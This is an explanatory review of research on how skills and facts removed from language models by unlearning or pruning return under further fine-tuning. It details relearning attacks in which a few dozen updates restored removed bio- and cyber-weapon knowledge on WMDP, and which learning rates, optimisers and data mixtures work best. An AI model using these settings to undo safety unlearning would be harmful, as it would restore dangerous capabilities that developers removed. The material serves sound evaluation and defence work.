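# How quickly removed skills and removed facts return when a language model is fine-tuned

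## What it means for a removed skill or fact to return

In research on language models, relearning occurs when a model regains, through further training, something that developers had tried to remove. Developers want to remove some abilities before they release a model, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but a short round of further training has often restored such abilities. Both skills, such as writing Python, and facts, such as the year of a coronation, can return, though they may not do so equally fast. No study appears to have removed a skill and a set of facts from one large model and compared their return under equal conditions. The comparison therefore relies on experiments with different tests and starting points, whose results are easy to misread.

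### Weights, pruning and unlearning

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. It calculates each prediction using adjustable numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. Training measures how badly the model predicted a stretch of real text, then shifts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. Developers first do this on an enormous amount of general text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller set of examples, starting from the weights of an already trained model.

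A language model's weights have no separate entry for a fact such as the capital of France, or a skill such as long division, that researchers could simply delete. One way to remove a fact or skill is pruning, which sets chosen weights, or whole neurons (the small units that the weights connect), to zero. Researchers also call this ablation when the aim is to knock out a function. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) chose neurons using two bodies of text, a forget set that represents what should be removed and a retain set that represents what should stay. They divided the strength of each neuron's response to the forget set by that of its response to the retain set, then zeroed the neurons with the highest ratios.

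Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen skill or body of facts. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting the text to be unlearned, called the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations on the forget set and leaves them alone on other text. Much of the field uses "unlearning" to mean erasing the influence of particular data points, often for privacy, while Pochinkov and Schoots use it to mean removing an ability such as coding, and both uses are relevant here.

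After any of these treatments, the model does badly on the forget set. The information may be gone, or the weights may still contain it while some other change keeps it out of the answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the difference formally. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, but a model could have been trained in a hypothetical world where it dated from 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably between the two worlds. With *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning process, this means that the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero, so knowing the weights does not help in guessing the answer. No one can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so researchers fine-tune the model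 and see what returns.

### Skills, facts and questions that need both

A skill is the ability to apply a shared procedure to new cases. For example, a model that has learned to multiply can handle pairs of numbers that never occurred together in its training text. A fact, here, is a single piece of information that can't be inferred from others. In an example from Deeb and Roger, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone infer that Pac-Man was released in 1980.

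Knowing some real facts makes it somewhat easier to guess others, since a rough sense of history rules out most centuries for most events. Multiple-choice questions can limit this by offering close alternatives. For example, the options in the question about Juan Carlos are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978.

Some tests measure both skills and facts. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, is often used to measure unlearning. Some of its questions require recalling a fact, such as what the "seccomp" mode in Linux restricts. Others require working out which arguments will make a short program return a certain value, so the model has to trace the code. If the program is in assembly language, the model must also know what each instruction does. Deeb and Roger filtered out these skill-based questions, which share templates and rely on similar facts,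 before they used WMDP to test the removal of facts. A rebound in the score on the full test could come from either kind of question, so it doesn't show whether skills or facts return faster.

### The relearning curve

A relearning curve plots performance on the removed skill or facts against the amount of fine-tuning. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured several relearning curves on a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They used different methods to make the model unlearn a tenth of the material, then fine-tuned each resulting version on the full set, including the unlearned tenth. They scored each version by extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning.

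| Passes through the fine-tuning data | Never-trained baseline | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

NPO (negative preference optimization) trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget-set answers. FRP, the pruning method Chen and colleagues propose, zeroes individual weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The never-trained baseline is a model trained only on the other nine tenths of the material and then fine-tuned in the same way.

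One way to summarize a curve is by the amount of training needed to reach a threshold. The baseline took ten passes, or epochs, to reach 0.365. The RMU model was past that level after one epoch, the NPO model reached it between the third and fifth, and the FRP model between the fifth and tenth. Another summary is the score after a fixed amount of training. A third is the area under the curve, which is larger when recovery is early or the final score is high, but which also depends on when the experimenter stops. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) keeps more of the curve's shape by reporting accuracy after each of five epochs and comparing the whole curve with that of a model retrained without the data. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead proposes a single delay score, which in its own tests moved together with accuracy during relearning.

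The comparison also depends on whether the horizontal axis counts steps, examples or tokens. A training step can process few examples or many, and a page of code contains far more tokens than "Aidan Li was born in 1965". A skill could therefore seem to return faster than a fact when measured in examples but slower when measured in tokens. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) cut the number of examples per step to a quarter in a chess model. In the longer runs, reaching the same level then took 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

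Older work on image classifiers counted "relearn time", which *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines as the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the removed data. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, found a flaw in it: some models recovered most of their accuracy within a few steps and then hovered just below the original score for a long time, so that a very quick recovery could count as a slow one. Their remedy, the anamnesis index, accepts a score within a margin *α* of the original, usually 5 to 10%, and divides by a baseline:

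*AIN = steps for the unlearned model to come within α ÷ steps for a model trained without the forget data to come within α*

An index near 1 means that the unlearned model relearns about as slowly as a baseline model that was never trained on the data. A value far below 1 suggests that some information remains, and one far above 1 suggests that unlearning has changed the weights so much that the change may be detectable. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, two methods reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0% and about 5%, but their indices were 0.81 and 0.11. The index is unreliable when the baseline learns almost immediately. Chundawat and colleagues got values above 200 with two other networks, which they attributed to a baseline that needed only one epoch. This matters for skills because a capable model may learn a new one very quickly.

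### Re-teaching or recovery

Suppose a model has lost its ability to multiply, and fine-tuning on a few hundred multiplication problems restores it. The fine-tuning may have made an ability still present in the weights accessible again, or it may have taught the model to multiply from scratch. Testing the model on problems outside the fine-tuning data does not distinguish these explanations, because a model that had relearned multiplication could also solve new problems.

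Independent facts allow a cleaner test, because researchers can fine-tune on some of the unlearned facts and test on others. The date of the Spanish succession can't be inferred from the date of Pac-Man, so if fine-tuning on the Pac-Man date restores the other, the other must still have been in the weights. This works only when the tested facts stay out of the fine-tuning set. Chen and colleagues' attacker trained on the same answers that the score covered, so the model could learn those facts afresh too. The never-trained baseline rose from 0.060 to 0.365, which shows that some of them were learned this way.

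The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the two cases differ. The facts are tested with four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%.

| Invented example | Skill | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 80% |
| After unlearning | 5% | 25% |
| After fine-tuning | 70% | 70% |
| Never-trained baseline after the same fine-tuning | 65% | 25% |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 65 points | 45 points |
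| Lead over the baseline | 5 points | 45 points |

The return of the facts is stronger evidence of retention than the return of the skill, even though the skill's score rose more. A model that never had the skill reaches 65% with the same fine-tuning, so ordinary learning could account for all or nearly all of the skill's recovery. The same fine-tuning doesn't improve the score of a model that never knew the facts, so the whole 45-point gain must come from what the unlearned model still contained. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) raises a related objection, that raw gains are hard to interpret across models with different starting scores, and relies on held-out accuracy after relearning instead.

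The skill in this example may still be fully intact. Because the baseline also ends up at 65%, retention would make little difference to the final score, so the result doesn't show whether the skill was deleted. Earlier points on the curve could help. If the unlearned model passed 60% after 20 examples and the baseline only after 500 (also invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.04 and retention would look likely.

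Comparisons with measured baselines have given mixed results. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods for language models, found that many unlearned models relearned the removed material faster than a model trained only on the retain set. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison on image generators, using 20 examples and 50 updates. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten content than the retrained control, but on celebrity faces, every one recovered more. Without the control, an experimenter might have taken any recovery on the digits as a sign of hidden information.

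The baseline also has to match the unlearned model in everything except the removed material. Marosi and Antal trained chess models without ever scoring them on their replies to check, then added those moves to the training. They measured how many tokens the models then needed to reach a set level, as a share of what a fresh model of the same size needs. From the most advanced checkpoints, this share was at most 0.10 to 0.78%, or 3.1 to 7.5% if one counts the warm-up steps before the new material arrived. Compared with a fresh model, then, a model that was never taught a skill can appear to be relearning it. As a control, Marosi and Antal relabelled the correct moves by a fixed scrambling rule. Fresh models learned the scrambled version just as easily, but the trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for it as for the real one. They had already learned much of what a reply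 to check requires from ordinary chess. The anamnesis index avoids this problem because its comparison model has trained on everything except the forget set.

For a skill like Python in a large model, a matching baseline means repeating the pretraining without any Python, which takes a lot of compute, and few studies have one. Training a small arithmetic model twice takes less compute, and later experiments on arithmetic include the baseline. The check takes much less compute for facts. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and ran their retraining on a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, so learning some birth years gave little or no help with the rest. They could not build an equivalent test for coding, because it is hard to find two sets of coding tasks where training on one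 doesn't improve performance on the other.

Tests on held-out facts can also miss knowledge that the model retains. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts may leave the others hidden, and accuracy on those would stay flat even though the model still stores them. The return of held-out facts is therefore good evidence that the model retained them, but their failure to return is much weaker evidence that they were removed.

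### How the attack settings change the curve

Researchers call fine-tuning that aims to bring removed material back a relearning attack, and the recovery curve depends heavily on how they run it. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same RMU model at five learning rates, each time for one pass through the forgotten and retained questions. They used AdamW, a common optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes).

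| Learning rate | Extraction strength after the attack | General ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.035 | 0.581 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.592 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.550 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 |

At the lowest rate, the unlearning looks nearly perfect. At the highest, it looks fairly good, but only because the attack damaged the model, reducing its general ability by almost a quarter. An experimenter who tried just one of these two rates would have called the method robust, yet a rate four times the lowest brought back most of the material.

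Changing the optimiser made as much difference. At a learning rate of 0.0001, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered nothing and left extraction strength at 0.035. Adagrad raised it to 0.597 with general ability intact, while Adafactor cut general ability by more than half. Chen and colleagues compared the optimisers only at that rate, and SGD might have recovered something at a higher one. AdamW rescales each step by the size of recent gradients and SGD does not, so the same rate can change the model much less under SGD.

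Recovery also depends on the data mixture. The RMU model scored 0.038 after one pass through the forgotten questions alone, 0.039 after one pass through the retained questions alone, and 0.461 after one pass through both together. Part of that gap probably comes from the number of updates, since the combined set is ten times the size of the forgotten set. The pattern does not fully hold for other models. In the same paper, a different RMU version of the same network rose from 0.056 to 0.420 when fine-tuned on the forgotten questions alone.

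A recovery curve for coding in one paper and a curve for historical dates in another may therefore differ because of the attacks rather than what the models had lost. Searching over settings and reporting the strongest recovery reduces this problem. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates for six epochs each and took the best score. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains on 10% or 30% of the forget set at three learning rates and reports the highest recovery on the rest. The baseline needs the same search, because the best of many attempts will score a little above chance even for a model with nothing to recover.

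## Unlearned facts: recovery after retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger built a full experiment on the idea of retraining a model on some unlearned facts and testing it on others. In their experiment, an attacker tries to undo the unlearning.

### How the test works

The developer of an unlearning method randomly splits a set of facts that the model knows into two parts, *T* and *V*. The developer applies the method to both parts, then gives the attacker the resulting weights and the facts in *T*. The attacker tries to get the model to answer questions about *V*.

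Success well above chance means that the mutual information between weights and answers was not zero. Deeb and Roger write the developer's goal as follows, where *θ* stands for the original weights and E for the average over random splits:

*U\* = argmin over U of { max over attacks A of E[ accuracy on V of A(U(θ), T) ] }*

The best unlearning method is the one that leaves the strongest possible attacker with the lowest score on *V*. Nobody can try every attack, so Deeb and Roger study one: fine-tuning the unlearned model on *T*. If unlearning has taught the model a general tendency not to answer questions about the unlearned facts, training it to answer those in *T* should also make it answer those in *V*.

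They ran most of the tests on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights, using four sets of facts.

| Set | Facts | Where the model learned them | Material to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Questions from a broad academic exam, in ten subject groups | Pretraining | Five of the ten groups |
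| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, after filtering | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Extra fine-tuning | Some of the MMLU groups |

Each set had five parts of 157 questions. The attacker trained on four of them, or 628 questions, and the test used the fifth. Deeb and Roger did this twice, testing on a different part each time, and averaged the results, which leaves a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points.

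The facts were unlearned as plain sentences, such as "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain", but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Unlearning is supposed to remove the fact itself, so it should still work when the format changes.

They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and a coefficient *α* sets the balance:

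*loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)*

The second method was RMU, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. To unlearn the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, for example, the model would read that it was 1971, 1973 and 1978. For the main results, Deeb and Roger made each method as strong as they could without reducing accuracy on the retained material by more than 5%.

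They summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

*recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining*

The original model also goes through the retraining, so any general benefit from practising the question format affects both the numerator and the denominator. Guessing alone scores about 25%, so the recovery rate would be above zero even if the facts had been completely removed. If the original model scored 80%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, and a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 70%.

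### Why the skill questions had to go

WMDP's skill questions would have undermined this design, because training on one can improve performance on the others. Deeb and Roger removed them by searching for phrases such as "What is the output". Near-duplicates cause the same problem, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger compared the questions and answers by similarity of meaning and deleted close matches, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They deliberately filtered aggressively, and most of the deleted questions had nothing wrong with them.

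The filtering makes the result for facts much more trustworthy, but it leaves the experiment with nothing to contribute on how a skill returns.

### Facts from pretraining came back

For the three sets of facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Before the attack, training on wrong answers had lowered accuracy less than gradient difference and RMU had, so there was less accuracy to recover.

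Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they also had to protect the model's other abilities. They used RMU on the Years set at increasing strengths, until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining often recovered the facts even when they removed the protection for other abilities entirely.

The result also doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers applied RMU. RMU's developers released their own unlearned version of another model, Zephyr-7B, and retraining recovered most of its lost accuracy. RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, was no more resistant to retraining. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, retraining reached the same accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

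These results don't measure how quickly the facts came back, because Deeb and Roger reported only the best score from their search over attack settings, not a relearning curve. Comparing the 88% with a relearning curve for coding therefore can't show whether the facts or the coding skill returns faster.

### Facts from fine-tuning did not always come back

The invented birthdays gave a different result. Llama 3 had never seen these names, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them. After RMU, retraining still recovered most of the birth years. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would give a rate of a little over 25%, so these two methods left almost no knowledge that retraining could recover.

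The attack may have missed information that was still there. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew birthdays were hidden rather than removed. They taught it the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the information had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second. They also required the model to keep answering questions about other invented people, which should have made the unlearning suppress particular birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83%.

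The attack can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least when the model hides them in this way. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that gradient difference and training on wrong answers had removed the birthdays in the main experiment rather than hidden them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse.

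This finding rests on one dataset, Random Birthdays, and it changed when Deeb and Roger corrected an error in that dataset. An earlier version accidentally listed a few names more than once with different birth years, and with that version the attack did recover the information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake because of a reviewer's question. After they replaced the duplicates, the attack no longer recovered most of the birth years after unlearning with those two methods.

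If the corrected result holds more widely, it affects much of the research on unlearning. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which uses invented authors, also test unlearning on facts that the model learned through fine-tuning. A method could look robust on such a benchmark and still fail on facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones developers worry about.

### Fifty documents restored most of WMDP

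Later work also recovered pretrained knowledge, with a smaller attack. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied a range of unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and then fine-tuned the resulting models on 50 documents from the forget set. They went through the documents five times in batches of four, or roughly 60 updates, and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The table gives accuracy on the full WMDP tests, where guessing would score 25%.

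| Method | Biology: unlearned | Biology: after attack | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: after attack | General knowledge: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | – | 44.2% | – | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 25.9% | 44.1% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 27.6% | 42.9% | 62.9% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 26.6% | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.8% |

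RMU appeared to have removed most of the biology knowledge and nearly all of the cybersecurity knowledge, but the attack brought both scores back to within half a point of the original. The attack recovered nothing after gradient ascent or gradient difference. Those two methods had damaged the model so much that it also scored at chance on general knowledge (last column), and 60 updates were not enough to repair it. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the attack also recovered nothing after RMU, because RMU had not lowered the score.

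The 50 documents that Ataee and Triantafillou used for retraining came from the same collection they had used for unlearning, so some may have contained answers to test questions. They also had no baseline model that had never been trained on the tested facts. Still, 50 documents could hardly supply the answers to 3,260 test questions, so ordinary learning is unlikely to explain a complete recovery. Recovery on harmless subjects related to the forgotten ones also suggests this. RMU had reduced accuracy on a small set of college biology and virology questions from 77.5% to 60%, and the attack restored it to 77.5%.

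The cybersecurity score is also harder to interpret because its recovery mixes facts with skills. Ataee and Triantafillou used the full WMDP, which includes questions about tracing code.

The study mainly aimed to measure what unlearning does inside a model. For each weight, it calculated how strongly the model's error on a given text depends on that weight, and how much this sensitivity changed after unlearning. Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1, the models with larger changes on the forgotten material tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). Some of that pattern is trivial, since methods that barely changed the model had nothing to recover, but it does mean that a large internal change is not evidence of removal.

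### Recovery spreads between subjects

The MMLU part of Deeb and Roger's experiment tested recovery across subjects. The attacker retrained the model on four groups of subjects, and the test questions came from a fifth group chosen to share little information with them. Retraining on a subject such as chemistry could therefore restore answers about business. The retraining can't have taught the model those answers, so unlearning must have hidden both subjects in a similar way.

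Retraining on text unrelated to the forgotten material can have a similar effect. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, compared retraining texts that were closely related, loosely related or unrelated to what the model had unlearned, and closer topics appeared to restore more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the texts differed in length and each was used for one full pass, so the longer ones produced more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score reached during retraining, most of the advantage of the closer topics disappeared.

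Loosely related text often restored almost as much as closely related text. For WMDP, the loosely related text was general biology. When the model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. But the measure here was overlap in wording with the original model's answers, and that overlap can increase without the answers becoming correct.

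RMU pushes the model's activations on every forget-set text towards the same random direction, which makes this kind of spread less surprising. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest that this adds a lot of noise to the model, obscuring knowledge it would otherwise use. They tested a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, changing weights in only three layers. Combined accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

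They also replaced the random direction with one that corresponds to truthfulness. This lowered WMDP accuracy nearly as much, to 28.2%, and improved the model's answers on a separate truthfulness test. It seems that a strong enough push in a suitable direction lowers accuracy, whether or not the direction is related to biology or hacking. An attack that undoes the push for one subject would then probably undo it for others. This is an inference from how the method works, but it fits the recovery of neighbouring subjects in Ataee and Triantafillou's test.

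### Similar wording can matter more than the same topic

Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences, more than their topic, determines which text restores a fact. They tested this on a Llama 2 model that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The facts to recover were the ten authors' full names, and each question gave an author's place and date of birth.

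They compared two retraining sets. One had the same topic and asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other had the same form and asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model had never unlearned. To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

*similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence)*

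The questions with the same form as the target questions had an average similarity to them of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for those on the same topic. The next table shows how often the model gave the right full name.

| Fine-tuning steps | Same topic | Same form | Never-trained baseline, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

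Retraining on questions about other people restored most of the names within 23 steps, while questions on the same topic restored none, even though they contained the missing names. This is good evidence that the model had retained the names, because a model that had never seen the ten authors learned no names from either set. With only ten authors, one name can move the score by about ten points, so the small drop after step 23 means little.

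Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the stock phrases that TOFU's answers repeat, such as "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent and similar methods mostly make the model worse at producing these phrases and don't remove the names themselves. When they supplied the opening of the answer, the model continued with the correct name about 90% of the time. Retraining on other authors' names restores the stock phrase, and the model can then give the forgotten name again.

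The same could be true of Deeb and Roger's attack, since their retraining and test questions shared one format. But similarity to the forget set can't fully explain their result, because they still recovered at least 88% after unlearning plain sentences and retraining on multiple-choice questions, which look quite different.

The evidence on wording is also weaker outside TOFU. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test with ten questions about Harry Potter, a subject Llama 2 had learned about in pretraining. Fine-tuning on trivia about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes restored the answers, sometimes with a higher score than before unlearning, while passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they contained answers to five of the ten questions. But another language model graded the replies on how well they answered the question, and some questions were as open as "What is the ultimate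 message of the Harry Potter series?" A model that had only started answering trivia questions again could score fairly well on such questions.

In the WMDP experiment, the key terms in a passage about two enzymes were replaced with nonsense, so that the enzymes belonged to a family of "stalactites". After about 24 fine-tuning steps on this text, the model answered questions about the real passage nearly as well as before unlearning. Fine-tuning on text that imitated the test questions restored much less. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the nonsense version kept one enzyme's name and some of the original phrasing, and there were only five test questions.

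Varying the stock phrases should help if they are the weak point. Yoon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each question about a name in a different style before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rewritten questions, the same attack no longer recovered any names, and writing the opening of the answer for the model no longer worked either. Rewriting also did less damage to the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep, but the average score for those authors was still only 0.31 out of 1, compared with 0.16 without rewriting. The model may therefore resist retraining partly because it is damaged. The method may also work less well on facts from pretraining, since these facts came from fine-tuning.

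### Relearning a single secret

All these tests need many facts so that some can be left out of the retraining, which isn't possible when a model has memorised just one secret. For this case, Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small model to recite one sentence inserted into its training data. They then applied five published unlearning methods and looked for traces with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. After each method, the probe still detected the memorised text with perfect accuracy.

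A model can't necessarily recite a text just because a probe can detect a trace of it. Rupa and Andy showed this in a separate test on Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model that had memorised several public texts. When they deleted the signal that the probe relied on from one layer, the probe lost most of its advantage at that layer, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before. We therefore can't infer from the probe's success whether an unlearned secret could come back.

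A more direct test would be to train the model on the secret again and count the updates until the model recites it. But if an edited model recites the secret after two updates, this does not prove that the secret was still there, because the training itself could have taught it. A single short sentence is very easy to memorise, so a model that had never seen it might also need only two or three updates.

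When both counts are that small, the difference between them could come from the learning rate or from chance. The anamnesis index has the same weakness when its baseline learns in a single epoch. Slower recovery wouldn't prove that the facts were removed either, since an edit can make a model harder to train without deleting anything.

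## Coding, mathematics and entity recognition: what was removed and what retraining restored

Researchers can't hold back part of a skill the way Deeb and Roger held back facts, but they can record how the score changes during retraining. What they can conclude from those scores depends on how they removed the skill and what they compare the scores with.

### Pruning the neurons that respond to code

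Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability from several families of open-weight models without making them worse at ordinary text. The forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages. The retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, minus the portion labelled as GitHub.

Their method starts from the observation that most neurons output a value near zero most of the time. A neuron that often moves away from zero on code probably does something useful there. They tried four measures of this importance, where *z* is the neuron's output on each item in a dataset:

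- frequency: the share of items on which *z* is above zero
- mean absolute value: the average of |*z*|
- root mean square: the square root of the average of *z*²
- standard deviation: how much *z* varies around its own average

The forget-to-retain ratio that decides which neurons to prune also includes a very small number *ε*, to avoid dividing by zero:

*score = importance on forget set ÷ (importance on retain set + ε)*

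For example, a neuron with an average absolute output of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. A neuron that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, so it is likely to stay, even though it responds more strongly to code. (These numbers are invented.)

The mean absolute value gave the most reliable results. Pochinkov and Schoots used it to choose 2% of the feed-forward neurons, which process each token separately, and set them to zero. They then recalculated every score on the pruned model and repeated the cycle, up to 50 times. Recalculating worked slightly better than pruning everything at once. One reason to recalculate is that another component sometimes takes over the function of a removed one, and a ranking based on the intact model would miss the replacement.

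In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly, not the share of programming exercises it can solve. The curves track accuracy during pruning, not during retraining, so this well-known removal of coding can't show how fast the skill would return.

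Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tested selective pruning for comparison. It removed grade-school mathematics while preserving Python, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. The two studies used different models, and the retain set of mathematics problems was much narrower than the Pile, so it may have protected fewer of the neurons that ordinary writing needs. If pruning has damaged a model's general command of language, retraining on code will repair that damage as well as restore coding skill, and both will raise the coding score.

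### Entity recognition after pruning half the neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, measured recovery after pruning on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. This is mostly a skill, since a model can use the surrounding words to label a name it has never seen, but facts also help, such as knowing that Damascus is a city.

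Lo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model with 66 million weights, for three epochs on a standard set of 14,987 labelled sentences. To find the neurons most involved with locations, they compared each neuron's average output on location words with its average output on other words. They zeroed the half of the model's neurons with the largest differences, then fine-tuned the model again on the same task.

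They also tested DistilGPT2, which has 82 million weights and reads text from left to right. For this model, they added a control in which they pruned the same number of neurons at random. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the real names it found.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, location neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
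|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of the skill, then recovered about 98% of what it had lost within two epochs of retraining. That is two-thirds of the three epochs it had needed to learn the task, though Lo and colleagues describe the recovery as rapid. Two epochs on this dataset come to about 30,000 sentences, or roughly 3,750 updates.

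Showing that the recovery was fast would have required a baseline that had never learned the task, such as a DistilBERT model with the same neurons missing and no earlier training in labeling names.

The first measurement also came too late to show a sharp rise in the first few hundred updates, which would probably have been the clearest sign that the pruned model still contained much of the skill. The labelling skill may have returned as early as the WMDP scores did in Ataee and Triantafillou's test, after roughly 60 updates, so these two epochs can't be compared with that figure.

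After eight epochs of retraining, the DistilGPT2 model with pruned location neurons scored 0.507, well above its score before pruning. DistilGPT2 had evidently not learned all it could in the original three epochs, so at least part of the later gain was new learning rather than recovery. Training an unpruned copy for the same eight extra epochs would have shown how much of the gain was new learning.

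Random pruning damaged DistilGPT2 far more than removing the supposedly crucial neurons did. The randomly pruned model therefore took longer to reach its old score, even though it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, compared with 0.069). Lo and colleagues cite this slower recovery as evidence that rapid recovery is specific to the removal of concept neurons, but it reflects the model's lower starting point.

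The position of the pruned neurons may explain the difference in damage. In DistilGPT2, only about 1% of the neurons most responsive to locations were in the first of the seven layers that Lo and colleagues analysed, so targeted pruning left that layer almost intact. Random pruning would have removed about half of it. In DistilBERT, where targeted pruning destroyed the skill, about 12% of the location neurons were in the first layer, close to an even share. DistilBERT may therefore have collapsed because it lost neurons throughout the network, whatever those neurons did. Lo and colleagues did not test this with a random pruning control on DistilBERT.

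The pruning wasn't selective within the task either. It targeted location names, but the scores in the table cover every type of name. In one DistilBERT run, the score for locations alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and returned to 0.941 after two epochs, and the overall score followed a similar pattern. The same happened when Lo and colleagues targeted person names.

The experiment shows that a model can perform the task again without half its neurons. The location concept reappeared largely in the middle layers, which is relevant to how redundantly the model had stored it. But the experiment gives no evidence that this skill returns faster than facts do.

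### Methods that hide or subtract a skill

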